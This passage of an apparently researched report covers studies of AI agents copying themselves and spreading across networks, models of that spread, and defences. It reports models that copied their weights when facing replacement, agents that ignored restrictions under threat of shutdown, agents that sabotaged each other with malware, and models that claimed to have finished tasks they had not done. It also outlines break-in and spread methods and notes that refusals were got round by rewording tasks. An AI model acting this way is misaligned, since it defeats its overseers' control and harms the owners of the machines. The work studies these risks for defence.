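- getting money or computing power, so that the copy has a machine to run on;
- getting the model's weights, which for a private model means taking them past the developer's security;
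- installing the copy and getting it to work; and
- keeping it running, which means holding on to the machine and avoiding shutdown.

Whether an agent would do any of this without instructions is a question of propensity, which researchers need different experiments to test.

### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai first reported self-replication in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). In a larger 2025 study, they tested 32 systems, each combining an open-weight model with the same general-purpose harness.

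The researchers told each agent to copy itself but didn't tell it how. The agent had to log in to a second machine, transfer its files, install whatever was missing, and start both the model and the harness. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy ran and responded to new requests. Both machines were containers on one physical server. Each system had ten attempts, and the researchers reset the containers before each one.

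Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each system had only ten attempts, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten. Some of the other 21 systems may therefore also have been able to copy themselves.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on related tasks and reported that the models could do only a few of the important ones. Pan and colleagues point out that the companies published too little about their harnesses for outsiders to repeat the tests. The harness Pan and colleagues used made the model plan three steps ahead, which may have helped.

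The tasks also differed. Pan and colleagues gave the agent a machine and the weights of the model to be copied, so it didn't need money or have to get past any security. Nobody tried to remove the copy afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that agents could install and run copies by early 2025, but it didn't test the other three capabilities.

### Testing the skills separately

RepliBench tests all four capabilities, but in separate tasks. The tasks fall into 20 groups, ranging from opening an account with a cloud computing company to copying weights out of a protected system. AISI simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where possible.

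AISI tested seven leading models, and none could do everything. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups. It reached that level in nine groups on the hardest version of each task.

If attempts are independent, a model can reach a pass@10 of 50% by succeeding on only 6.7% of them. An agent with that success rate at each of four stages would complete all four about once in 50,000 runs if it had one try per stage, and about 6% of the time if it had ten. An agent can easily try ten times to install software, but it may not get ten chances to fool a bank or to take weights from a company that is watching for theft.

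The models did best with well-defined systems, such as a cloud provider's website or a cryptocurrency payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They struggled to get model weights past realistic defences or set up copies that would keep running. They failed completely at an identity check that required a photograph and a matching fake ID, but UK AISI expected these results to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the tests.

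Models may have failed some of the tasks because they were unwilling to do them. They sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or left out steps that seemed unethical. At other times they claimed to have finished a task without doing anything. A low score could therefore understate what a model can do, especially if someone trains it not to refuse.

AISI concludes that a model that can't do these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, though a model might do them all and still be unable to combine them. RepliBench is therefore most informative when models fail it. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. AISI still thought these two models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

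The models remained weakest at the later steps, installing copies and keeping access to the machines. This kind of weakness may not show up in an average success rate. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages gets through all four 13% of the time. If it succeeds 90% of the time at two stages and 30% at the other two, its average is still 60%, but it gets through all four only 7% of the time.

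Leading models struggled in 2025 with a step that much weaker models had managed for Pan and colleagues, probably because AISI's tests required more. In one AISI task, an agent must set up copies across a network of machines, and then a copy must do the same. It is also much easier to set up a copy that answers one request than one that keeps working for weeks.

*SOCK* adds little evidence. Eight models each tried five simple tasks, passing 26 of the 40 attempts. The agents had to copy their own code or start a process that would keep running, but not move a model's weights. GPT-5 passed two tasks while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, so the scores may reflect how the models handled the test's tight time and computing limits more than their general ability.

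### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could copy a model onto a machine it first had to break into. The agent started on one machine with the model's files and a single set of instructions. It had to find a weakness in a website on a second machine, use it to take control, and install a copy of the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Some of the copies made further copies on other machines.

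| Agent's model | Availability | Successful runs, excluding refusals | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed, May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed, November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed, February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Closed, August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
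| GPT-5.1 | Closed, November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed, March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen agents copied themselves, because the Claude and GPT agents all installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would also have to get its weights out of Anthropic and then probably find much more powerful hardware to run them on.

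The rise from 6% to 81% is too large to be due to chance. With this many runs, a measured 6% is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 18%, and a measured 81% with about 65% to 90%. But the improvement did not come from getting better at breaking in, because even the oldest Claude model took full control of the target every time.

| Share of runs that reached each stage, excluding refusals | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
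|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Weights on the target | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Model started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answering requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Opus 4.5 was much better than Opus 4 at moving the weights, and Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 at getting the installed model to answer. Breaking into these websites was already easy, so most of the progress was in ordinary technical work that companies want their models to do well. A developer would struggle to hold back that skill without making its coding agents worse.

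GPT-5 also got login details for the target in nearly every run, but neither it nor GPT-5.1 produced a working copy. GPT-5.4, which came four months after GPT-5.1, produced one in a third of its runs. A tester who saw GPT-5.1 fail 85 times in a row might reasonably have concluded that the danger was some way off.

The open-weight models failed more often at both the break-in and the copying. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, but it started the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, in only half of those. Air and colleagues found that later failures usually came from running out of context or from file transfers that took too long, so a better harness might prevent many of them. The comparisons between open and closed models were also not quite fair, because each Claude or GPT agent did the whole job alone in a different harness. The strongest open-weight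 result came from Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and smaller model that runs on a single high-end chip.

Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of capability, but it matters a great deal for some models, since GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time and Qwen3.5-122B 62%. Refusals are a real obstacle with a closed model but offer little protection with an open-weight one. Air and colleagues could get round Qwen's refusals by describing the task differently, and anyone with the weights can train them out.

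The targets were also much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple, deliberate weakness, no defences, and login details stored where a real website would rarely keep them. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that the machine had suitable chips. An agent on the internet would have to find such a machine itself, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. The experiment ended once the copy worked, so nobody tried to detect or remove it.

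As success rates rose, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped treating self-replication as a reason to hold back a model, a change that Air and colleagues trace through the companies' safety policies. Anthropic originally treated self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the list of triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't affect whether the company can release a model.

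### Would an agent copy itself without instructions?

Unless someone deliberately launches an agent to copy itself, the agent would need some tendency to do so on its own initiative. Researchers have seen such behaviour mainly in situations they designed to provoke it.

Air and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. In one, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers planned to replace them. In the other, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Pan and colleagues also reported cases in which an agent working on another task learned that people intended to shut it down, and then copied itself without being told to.

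By contrast, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025. Both findings can be true if the behaviour depends heavily on the situation, as the gap between 0.5% and 35% suggests. Neither finding measures how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to use more ordinary situations. They ran 21 models on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run many instances of a program across a group of computers. In one scenario, the agent was part of an online service with too many requests to handle, and it had to bring the load down to a healthy level. The instructions never asked for copies, so the agent had to decide for itself that it needed them, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains about an earlier version of this test.

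Three instances were enough, so Zhang and colleagues counted any more as overuse. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both made copies in all ten of their runs. Claude made 20 copies and never exceeded the limit, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time. Two models with the same ability to make copies can therefore behave very differently, and a test of capability alone would miss this difference.

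However, making copies was not in itself misbehaviour. Kubernetes is designed to add instances when a service is busy, and a human engineer would have done the same. The overuse rate is closer to a measure of waste than of a tendency to spread.

A more revealing version of the test forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then stopped copying altogether, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten runs, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped. Qwen3-32B made copies in nine runs, and OpenAI's o4-mini dropped from nine runs to two. When the researchers added that a failed agent would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini made copies in three runs. That difference of one run in ten could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign that a threat to its survival can lead a model to ignore restrictions.

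In the other scenario, an automatic process kept removing instances of the agent's service to save resources. The agent's main mission was to keep the service available, which it could do by "escaping", or setting up a separate deployment that the process didn't touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overuse rate rose from 0% in the busy-service scenario to 70% in this one, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0% to 90%. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 100% to 0%. A model that is cautious in one situation may not be cautious in another.

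An agent that escaped was following its instructions to keep the service running despite the removals, so the results don't show that any model was trying to avoid shutdown for its own sake. The agent also ignored the cluster owner's evident wish to save resources, which is a real but separate problem.

The closed models also weren't copying themselves in Pan and colleagues' sense. Their weights stayed on the companies' servers, and each new instance in the cluster sent its requests there.

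*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory's update of its earlier report, republishes the removal scenario. The figures match those of Zhang and colleagues almost exactly, so the update is not independent confirmation. The models in this part of the update date from 2025 or earlier, and 11 of the 21 made too many copies at least once.

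The one discrepancy concerns whether reasoning before acting makes a model more restrained. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B made too many copies in 70% of runs when it reasoned first and 40% when it didn't, while Liu and colleagues report the reverse. Liu and colleagues' update is probably right, because under Zhang and colleagues' formula for overall risk, a model that makes too many copies in 40% of runs can't score above 0.70, yet they give the version without reasoning a score of 0.85. If the update is right, the model made too many copies less often when it reasoned first, as it did in the busy-service scenario.

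Individual runs that Liu and colleagues describe also suggest that many of the extra copies were mistakes. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a new deployment that worked, then checked the old one, saw that it was still shrinking, and set up another. Qwen2.5-72B kept adding instances to the deployment that the automatic process was cutting back. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies over ten runs, more than any other model, but escaped in only two of those runs. An agent that can't tell when it has finished may keep making copies even if it has no tendency to spread.

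### Copying scripts is not copying a model

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents created software that copied itself, without being asked to. Three instances of the same Claude model, each with its own machine, had to rewrite a program on a fourth machine. Each had to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

*Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* quotes Anthropic's account of a "turf war" between AI agents. Over four hours, the agents concluded that the others were deliberately getting in their way. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs. Some planted malware disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic describes it as increasingly aggressive and self-replicating. In other runs, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching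 a turf war*, agents recognised the conflict and asked a person to step in.

The scripts copied only themselves. Like a traditional computer worm, a script of this kind contains no model, so it can't adapt to obstacles its author didn't foresee. If Anthropic had switched off its model, any scripts still running would have continued without an agent directing them.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents would copy themselves, but it does show agents using sabotage and self-copying code to finish an ordinary programming job, without any threat to shut them down. An agent might likewise see copies of itself as a way to get its task done. The researchers had deliberately given the agents incompatible jobs, although SecurityWeek reports that they based the test on behaviour the company had already seen in real use.

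### A review that left out the newest evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

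The review assessed only two studies of self-replication, Pan and colleagues' 2025 study and RepliBench. It judged the first to be weak evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and the second to be weak evidence that they can't. Under the review's rules, evidence that conflicts in this way is rated "speculative". The rating describes the state of the evidence and doesn't mean that self-replication is unlikely.

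The findings conflict less than the rating suggests, and can both be right, because the studies tested different things. Pan and colleagues found that some agents could install a copy of themselves on a machine that was open to them. AISI tested whether models could do everything that replication on the internet requires, and in early 2025 they couldn't. Uuk and colleagues themselves describe the studies as complementary, since one tests many separate skills and the other tests fewer skills in combination.

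The review is also out of date on this subject. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, and it does not cite the experiment by Air and colleagues. With that experiment included, two studies would support the capability and one would count against it, which might be enough to raise the rating to "weakly plausible". Including the experiment would not change the review's other main finding, that nobody had shown an agent replicating without help through a realistic series of obstacles.

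| What an agent needs | Pan and colleagues | RepliBench | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or computing power | Researchers provided the machine | Separate, partly simulated tasks | Agents broke into a weak machine that researchers had chosen |
| Weights | Agents already had them | Separate tasks with security of varying strength | Agents already had Qwen's weights |
| Installing and running a copy | Tested in full | Separate tasks | Tested in full |
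| Keeping the copy running | Nobody tried to remove it | Separate tasks | Nobody tried to remove it |

Air and colleagues tested a break-in and a full installation together, which earlier studies had not done. No agent in these experiments had to find a suitable machine on its own, get a private model's weights past real security, and keep the copy running while someone tried to remove it. Better tests could fill some of these gaps. But the most direct way to test whether a self-copying agent can survive on the internet would be to release one, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can responsibly make tests of the most dangerous capabilities fully realistic.

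## How reliable must a self-copying agent be to keep spreading?

A population of self-copying agents can grow if each copy sets up, on average, more than one new working copy before someone removes it. This can happen even when most attempts fail, as long as each copy makes enough attempts.

Suppose each copy makes n attempts before removal, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The average number of new copies per copy, called the reproduction number, is

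R = np.

The spread of a self-copying agent can be modeled as a branching process, in which each copy independently makes some number of new copies. If the average number, R, is 0.8, a hundred copies lead to about 80 in the next generation, then 64, then 51, until none are left. If R is 1.2, they lead to about 120, then 144, then 173. If R is exactly 1, the population stays level on average, but random variation eventually takes it to zero. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi applied this result to computer worms in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*. If each attempt has probability p of infecting a new machine, a worm is certain to die out when each infected machine makes no more than 1/p attempts. Above that limit, it has some chance of spreading indefinitely.

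In the break-in experiment by Air and colleagues, Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 33% and Opus 4.6 in 81%. At those rates, a copy would need 17, 4 and 2 attempts respectively to bring R above 1. So an agent that fails 94% of the time can keep spreading if each copy gets at least 17 attempts.

A population with R below 1 can still do damage before it disappears. Each starting copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, including itself, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. Sellke and colleagues calculated that if each machine infected by Code Red, a 2001 worm, could have contacted only 10,000 addresses, R would have been about 0.84 and the worm would very probably have infected fewer than 360 of the roughly 360,000 vulnerable machines.

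### Dying out by chance

Even if R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is above 1, the first copy may fail at every attempt. If it makes 17 attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that all of them fail. If it does succeed, its few copies may all fail in turn.

Let q be the chance that the line descended from one copy eventually dies out. For that to happen, the lines of all its new copies have to die out too. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when there are many attempts with a small chance each, then

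q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

For R = 1.5, the solution is about 0.42, so the line descended from a single starting copy has about a 42% chance of dying out. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 1 in 6,000.

However, ten copies of one model in one company's network are not independent. If there is a 5% chance that a single patch or shutdown removes them all, their chance of dying out is at least 5%, no matter how many copies there are.

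Two populations with the same R can also have different odds of dying out. An agent with 25 attempts at 6% and one with 2 attempts at 75% both have an R of 1.5. The first agent's line dies out about 40% of the time, but the second's dies out only 11% of the time, because the second agent rarely fails to make at least one copy. Unpredictable removal raises the risk. If defenders find copies at random moments, so that some last for minutes and others for days, a line with an R of 1.5 dies out about 67% of the time.

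Reliability is most valuable when R is barely above 1 and only one copy has escaped. If each copy makes 17 attempts to copy itself, each with a 6% chance of success, R is 1.02 and the line dies out 96% of the time. With two attempts at 81%, it dies out about 5.5% of the time.

Early luck also affects how fast a surviving population grows. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the fastest few outbreaks. A defence that can handle only the average outbreak would therefore fail regularly.

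### How quickly defenders must remove copies

If an attempt takes one hour, a copy that lasts T hours makes T attempts, so R is above 1 when T is greater than 1/p. To make the population shrink, defenders have to remove copies within 1/p hours on average.

| Success rate | Attempts needed for R above 1 | Average removal time that holds R at 1 | Expected copies after a day if nobody removes any |
|---|---|---|---|
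| 6% | 17 | 17 hours | 4 |
| 33% | 4 | 3 hours | About 940 |
| 81% | 2 | 1.2 hours | About 1.5 million |

Raising the success rate from 6% to 81% therefore leaves defenders less than a tenth of the time. The removal times assume that each attempt takes one hour, which is a reasonable guess because Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If attempts took half an hour, the removal times would all halve. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

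A few neglected machines can greatly raise the average time that copies survive. Suppose defenders remove 90% of copies after one hour but overlook the other 10% for 100 hours. The average is then almost 11 hours. Removal at that pace would be fast enough to contain an agent that succeeds 6% of the time, but not one that succeeds 33% of the time.

Moore and colleagues' simulations of the Code Red worm agree well with this formula. Each infected machine in their model tried ten addresses a second. Cutting infected machines off within 20 minutes contained the worm, but with any longer delay it would eventually have reached every vulnerable machine. About one address in 11,930 was vulnerable, according to Sellke and colleagues' figures, so a copy trying ten a second needs about 20 minutes to find one.

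### Two faulty worms

The worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988 did harm because it copied itself too often. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without slowing anyone's computer, so it checked whether each machine already had a copy. Morris feared that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one.

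Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a machine already had a copy. A machine that reported a copy 70 times would end up with about ten extra ones, all of them contacting other machines too. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the instructions arrived too late because the network was so clogged. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

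The extra copies didn't help the worm reach new machines, and may have hindered it by crashing machines it had already infected. An AI agent that can't tell when it has finished copying itself, like some in the Kubernetes tests, could do the same kind of damage.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, spread extremely fast although almost every attempt failed. Sellke and colleagues estimated that only about one internet address in 36,000 was vulnerable. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that each copy tried an average of 4,000 addresses a second early on. At that rate, a copy would need about nine seconds to find its next victim, so defenders would have had to remove copies within about nine seconds on average to stop the spread. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts the early doubling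 time at 8.5 seconds.

Slammer also contained programming errors in its random-number generator, which limited each copy to only some of the internet's addresses. But the copies started from different points, so together they covered nearly every address. Moore and colleagues report that the worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then few vulnerable machines were left to infect. Although the worm carried no destructive code, its traffic disrupted flights and cash machines.

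Today's AI agents are far slower than Slammer, which fit in a single 404-byte message. The largest model in the break-in experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes. An agent can make far fewer attempts in a day, so it depends much more on each one succeeding.

### Easy targets, and too few of them

The success rates in the table come from tests on easy targets that the researchers chose. On the internet, an agent would also have to find its targets. If only one in 1,000 machines it tried were usable, a success rate of 81% would fall to 0.081%, and a copy would need about 1,235 attempts instead of two.

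Having few usable targets may not stop an agent, which might rule out most machines in seconds. Its spread depends on how long it takes to find and attack each usable target. If the search takes ten hours and the attack takes one, then at an 81% success rate defenders have about 13.6 hours to remove a copy, compared with 1.2 hours if no search were needed. Better tools for finding targets could shorten the time defenders have, even if the agent's success rate stayed the same.

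Usable targets also run out. If copies choose targets at random, R is proportional to the share of targets still available. A population that starts with an R of 1.5 stops growing once a third of its targets are infected or repaired, and one that starts with an R of 5 stops growing once 80% are infected or repaired.

How long the population of copies then lasts depends on how owners clean their machines. If they fix the weakness that let the agent in, the number of targets keeps shrinking and the population eventually dies out. If they only delete the copy, another can break in, and the population may persist for a long time.

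Air and colleagues expect the number of usable targets to grow over the longer term, as capable models get smaller and more organisations install chips powerful enough to run them.

### Can copies make further copies?

The branching model assumes that a copy is as capable as the original. To check this, Air and colleagues had copies of Qwen3.5-122B attack further machines. Each hop, or step from one machine to the next, used a target with a different kind of weakness, and the third hop used two.

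| | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, excluding refusals | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Took full control of the target | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Moved the weights there | 19% | 19% | 17% |
| Produced a working copy | 19% | 9% | 6% |

At those success rates, a copy would need 6 attempts at the first hop, 12 at the second and 17 at the third to make more than one new copy on average. An agent that attempted each hop only once would complete all three in about 1 in 1,000 runs.

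The success rate fell because a smaller share of copies ran after their weights had arrived. On the first hop, every such copy worked, compared with 10 of 22 on the second and 6 of 16 on the third. Copies broke into the later targets more often and moved the weights about as often as before. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. The different targets may explain it, or installations may have become messier with each hop, because later runs started from machines that an agent had set up.

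These runs also started from copies the researchers already knew worked, and in most runs the researchers' software launched the next attack. In a stricter version, the agent had to set up the copy and start it on the next target. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 2 of 32 runs and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, both about 6%.

A separate demonstration used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second and installed a copy of itself, which broke into the third, and so on. The chain reached all four machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop, before the researchers stopped it.

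No person helped during the chain, but the researchers had set up each target and made sure the agent could find it. The chain also grew by only one machine at a time, because each copy had a single target. If the model's 33% success rate against the original target had applied at each step, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. One completed chain shows that a copy of a copy can make another, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

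### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, tested spread on a whole network instead of a fixed chain. Their worm used a 2025 open-weight model that fits on one high-end chip. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and smaller devices, and left it alone for a week each time.

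On average, the worm took control of 23 machines and put copies on 20 of them, or 62% of the network. It went through about five generations in a typical run, and seven in two runs. It took around five days to reach half the machines.

The agents gained full control in 44% of attempts and installed a copy on 88% of the machines they controlled. Each attempt therefore had roughly a 39% chance of producing a new copy, so three attempts by each copy would be enough to bring R above 1. In two thirds of the failed attacks, the agent had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code.

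The worm's copies made up for these failures by cooperating. When one copy gave up on a machine, another could try again with a fresh approach. Copies shared the passwords they found and reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine at once. Growth slowed as easy targets ran out, which the branching model would predict.

A traditional worm loses all its targets once their owners fix the flaws it was built to exploit. The Toronto worm could look for other flaws. On three additional machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training had ended, it read published descriptions of the flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This gives it more targets, so R would take longer to fall.

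However, most of these copies contained no model. Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have a chip powerful enough to run one. Copies on the rest consisted of the harness, which sent requests to a model running elsewhere. A few powerful machines can therefore support many ordinary ones, which removes one limit on growth, but copies without a model stop working if they can't reach one.

In the main experiment, all the copies used a shared pool of the laboratory's chips, so Guan and colleagues tested the full process separately. The agent set up both the model and the harness in 22 of 32 attempts. The shared pool may also have made the worm spread faster than it would have on stolen chips alone.

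The worm spread slowly by historical standards because attacking each machine took hundreds of requests to the model. If it had grown exponentially, reaching half the network in five days would mean doubling about every 29 hours, and removing copies within about 42 hours on average would have stopped it. Growth was actually closer to linear at first, so the earliest copies probably reproduced faster than this estimate implies and later ones more slowly. Guan and colleagues expect the worm to spread faster as chips and models improve.

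Nobody removed any copies during the experiment, so we can't tell from the results whether R would stay above 1 against a real defence. The conditions also favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one known weakness, none ran security software that could detect or block an attack, and every machine could reach every other. On a real network, a copy might spend most of its time attacking machines it could never get into. But the researchers deliberately left out any ability to hide, which a criminal would probably add.

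### When a population needs a minimum size

In the basic model, each copy's chance of success doesn't depend on how many copies there are. If copies cooperate, as they did in the Toronto experiment, a larger population may be more capable. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) show in *Ecology of AI Agents* that this can create a threshold size below which a population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

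In their model, all N agents work together on one attempt to expand. If it succeeds, the population gains κ new agents for every existing one. In the same period, it loses a fraction μ of its members. The reproduction number is therefore

R = κp(N)/μ,

where p(N) is the chance that N agents succeed together. Crawley and Tanaka assume that this chance rises with N as follows:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

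Here p₀ is the success rate that testers measured with N₀ agents, and β describes how much the agents gain from working together. If β is zero, population size makes no difference and there is no minimum.

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, so R is 0.5. They set β at 0.035, so each doubling of the population lowers the failure rate by about 2.4% of its value. It takes almost five doublings to lower the failure rate from 90% to 80%, which makes the minimum size about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents, or even 400, would see a population that couldn't sustain itself, while 500 agents running the same model could grow.

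The minimum is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β at 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did, from OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting known software flaws. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the minimum then ranges from about 90 to 1,800 agents. Each estimate rests on only three results, for 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the test did not involve setting up new agents. Crawley and Tanaka use the estimates only to check that their formula is plausible, and they do not claim that any current population is near its minimum.

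Large groups have disadvantages too. If coordination becomes so difficult that extra agents get in the way, there may be a maximum size as well as a minimum. In one version of the example, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 agents grow. A large group is also easier to notice, so μ might rise with N, although the basic model holds it constant.

Luck matters more in this model than its equations suggest, because all the agents succeed or fail together. Suppose a success adds half as many agents as there already are, and the population loses 10% in every round. At the minimum size, the population grows by 40% in one round out of five and shrinks by 10% in the other four. The average change per round is zero, but after those five rounds the population is at 92% of its original size. With these numbers, a typical population would need about 1,900 agents, not 463, to hold steady.

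Even so, Crawley and Tanaka point out a real gap in testing. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. They recommend gradually increasing the size of test populations in controlled conditions and repeating the measurements for each new generation of models, because a more capable model needs fewer agents to reach the minimum.

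### Growing by recruitment

A group of misbehaving agents can also grow without making copies, by recruiting agents that are already running. Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading messages from other agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to an epidemic, in which harmful behaviour spreads if agents pass it on faster than they recover or their operators isolate them.

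The researchers tested how easily agents adopt such behaviour in 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, agents took a prohibited action at most 5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a record of prohibited work already under way and told the agent to continue, it did so 40% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. At those rates, the behaviour would spread if each affected agent exposed just two or three others before anyone stopped it.

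Wu and colleagues did not observe a chain of agents influencing one another without help. The inserted record also looked like the agent's own earlier work, and a message from an unfamiliar agent might persuade far fewer agents.

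## Could defenders stop self-copying agents?

Defenders can push R below 1 by making copying harder or by removing copies sooner. Several obstacles already make copying hard, but some are weakening as models get smaller and suitable hardware becomes more common.

### Barriers to copying

To run its own model, a copy needs a machine whose AI chips have enough memory. Air and colleagues think that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have such chips, though they give no count. Their largest model needed two high-end chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Two newer, smaller models ran on a single older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and both are small enough for a top consumer graphics card. The Toronto worm needed fewer powerful machines, because most of its copies sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. The need for powerful hardware limits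 self-copying today, but it will probably become less of a limit every year.

An agent would also have to find these machines, and Air and colleagues did not test whether it could. The search may be easier than it sounds. The group that used the PHP flaws to attack firewalls narrowed about 19,000 devices down to 240, and software can do much of that kind of sorting. There is too little evidence for defenders to rely on the search being difficult.

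Real networks often have defences that the test networks lacked. Firewalls can block suspicious requests to a website, rate limits can slow repeated attempts, and security software on each machine can look for malicious behaviour. These would lower the agents' success rates, but neither experiment measured by how much. Patching also removes targets, but often too late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch comes out.

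The most dependable defence may be segmentation, dividing a network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs for its work. If a copy can reach only one machine it could infect, it can make at most one new copy, no matter how skilled it is or how often it tries. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that the Toronto researchers expect good segmentation to substantially contain their worm. Segmentation fails if an agent can take over the equipment that separates the segments, and the October attacks showed that firewalls can have serious flaws.

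It is harder still for the strongest models to copy themselves, because their weights sit on guarded company servers and running them may take specialised hardware. But such a model could still spread a weaker one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the break-in experiment by installing Qwen. In some runs it downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying the file it had been given, although nobody had suggested this. The substitute would be roughly half a year behind the best closed models at hacking.

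An agent could also try to rent its machines. At $1 to $2 an hour each, a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, so a large population would need a large income. The agent might also have to pass an identity check. No model passed the one in AISI's early-2025 tests, though better image generators may make such checks easier to pass. An agent could avoid both obstacles by breaking into machines, or by having a human accomplice pay the bill and pass the check.

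### A person's worm and an agent acting alone

These barriers are much lower for a worm that a person releases on purpose than for an agent that starts spreading on its own initiative.

| | Worm released by a person | Agent acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to spread | The person supplies it | The agent needs some tendency to spread |
| Weights | Any open-weight model, with its refusals trained out | Its own, if it can get them, or a substitute |
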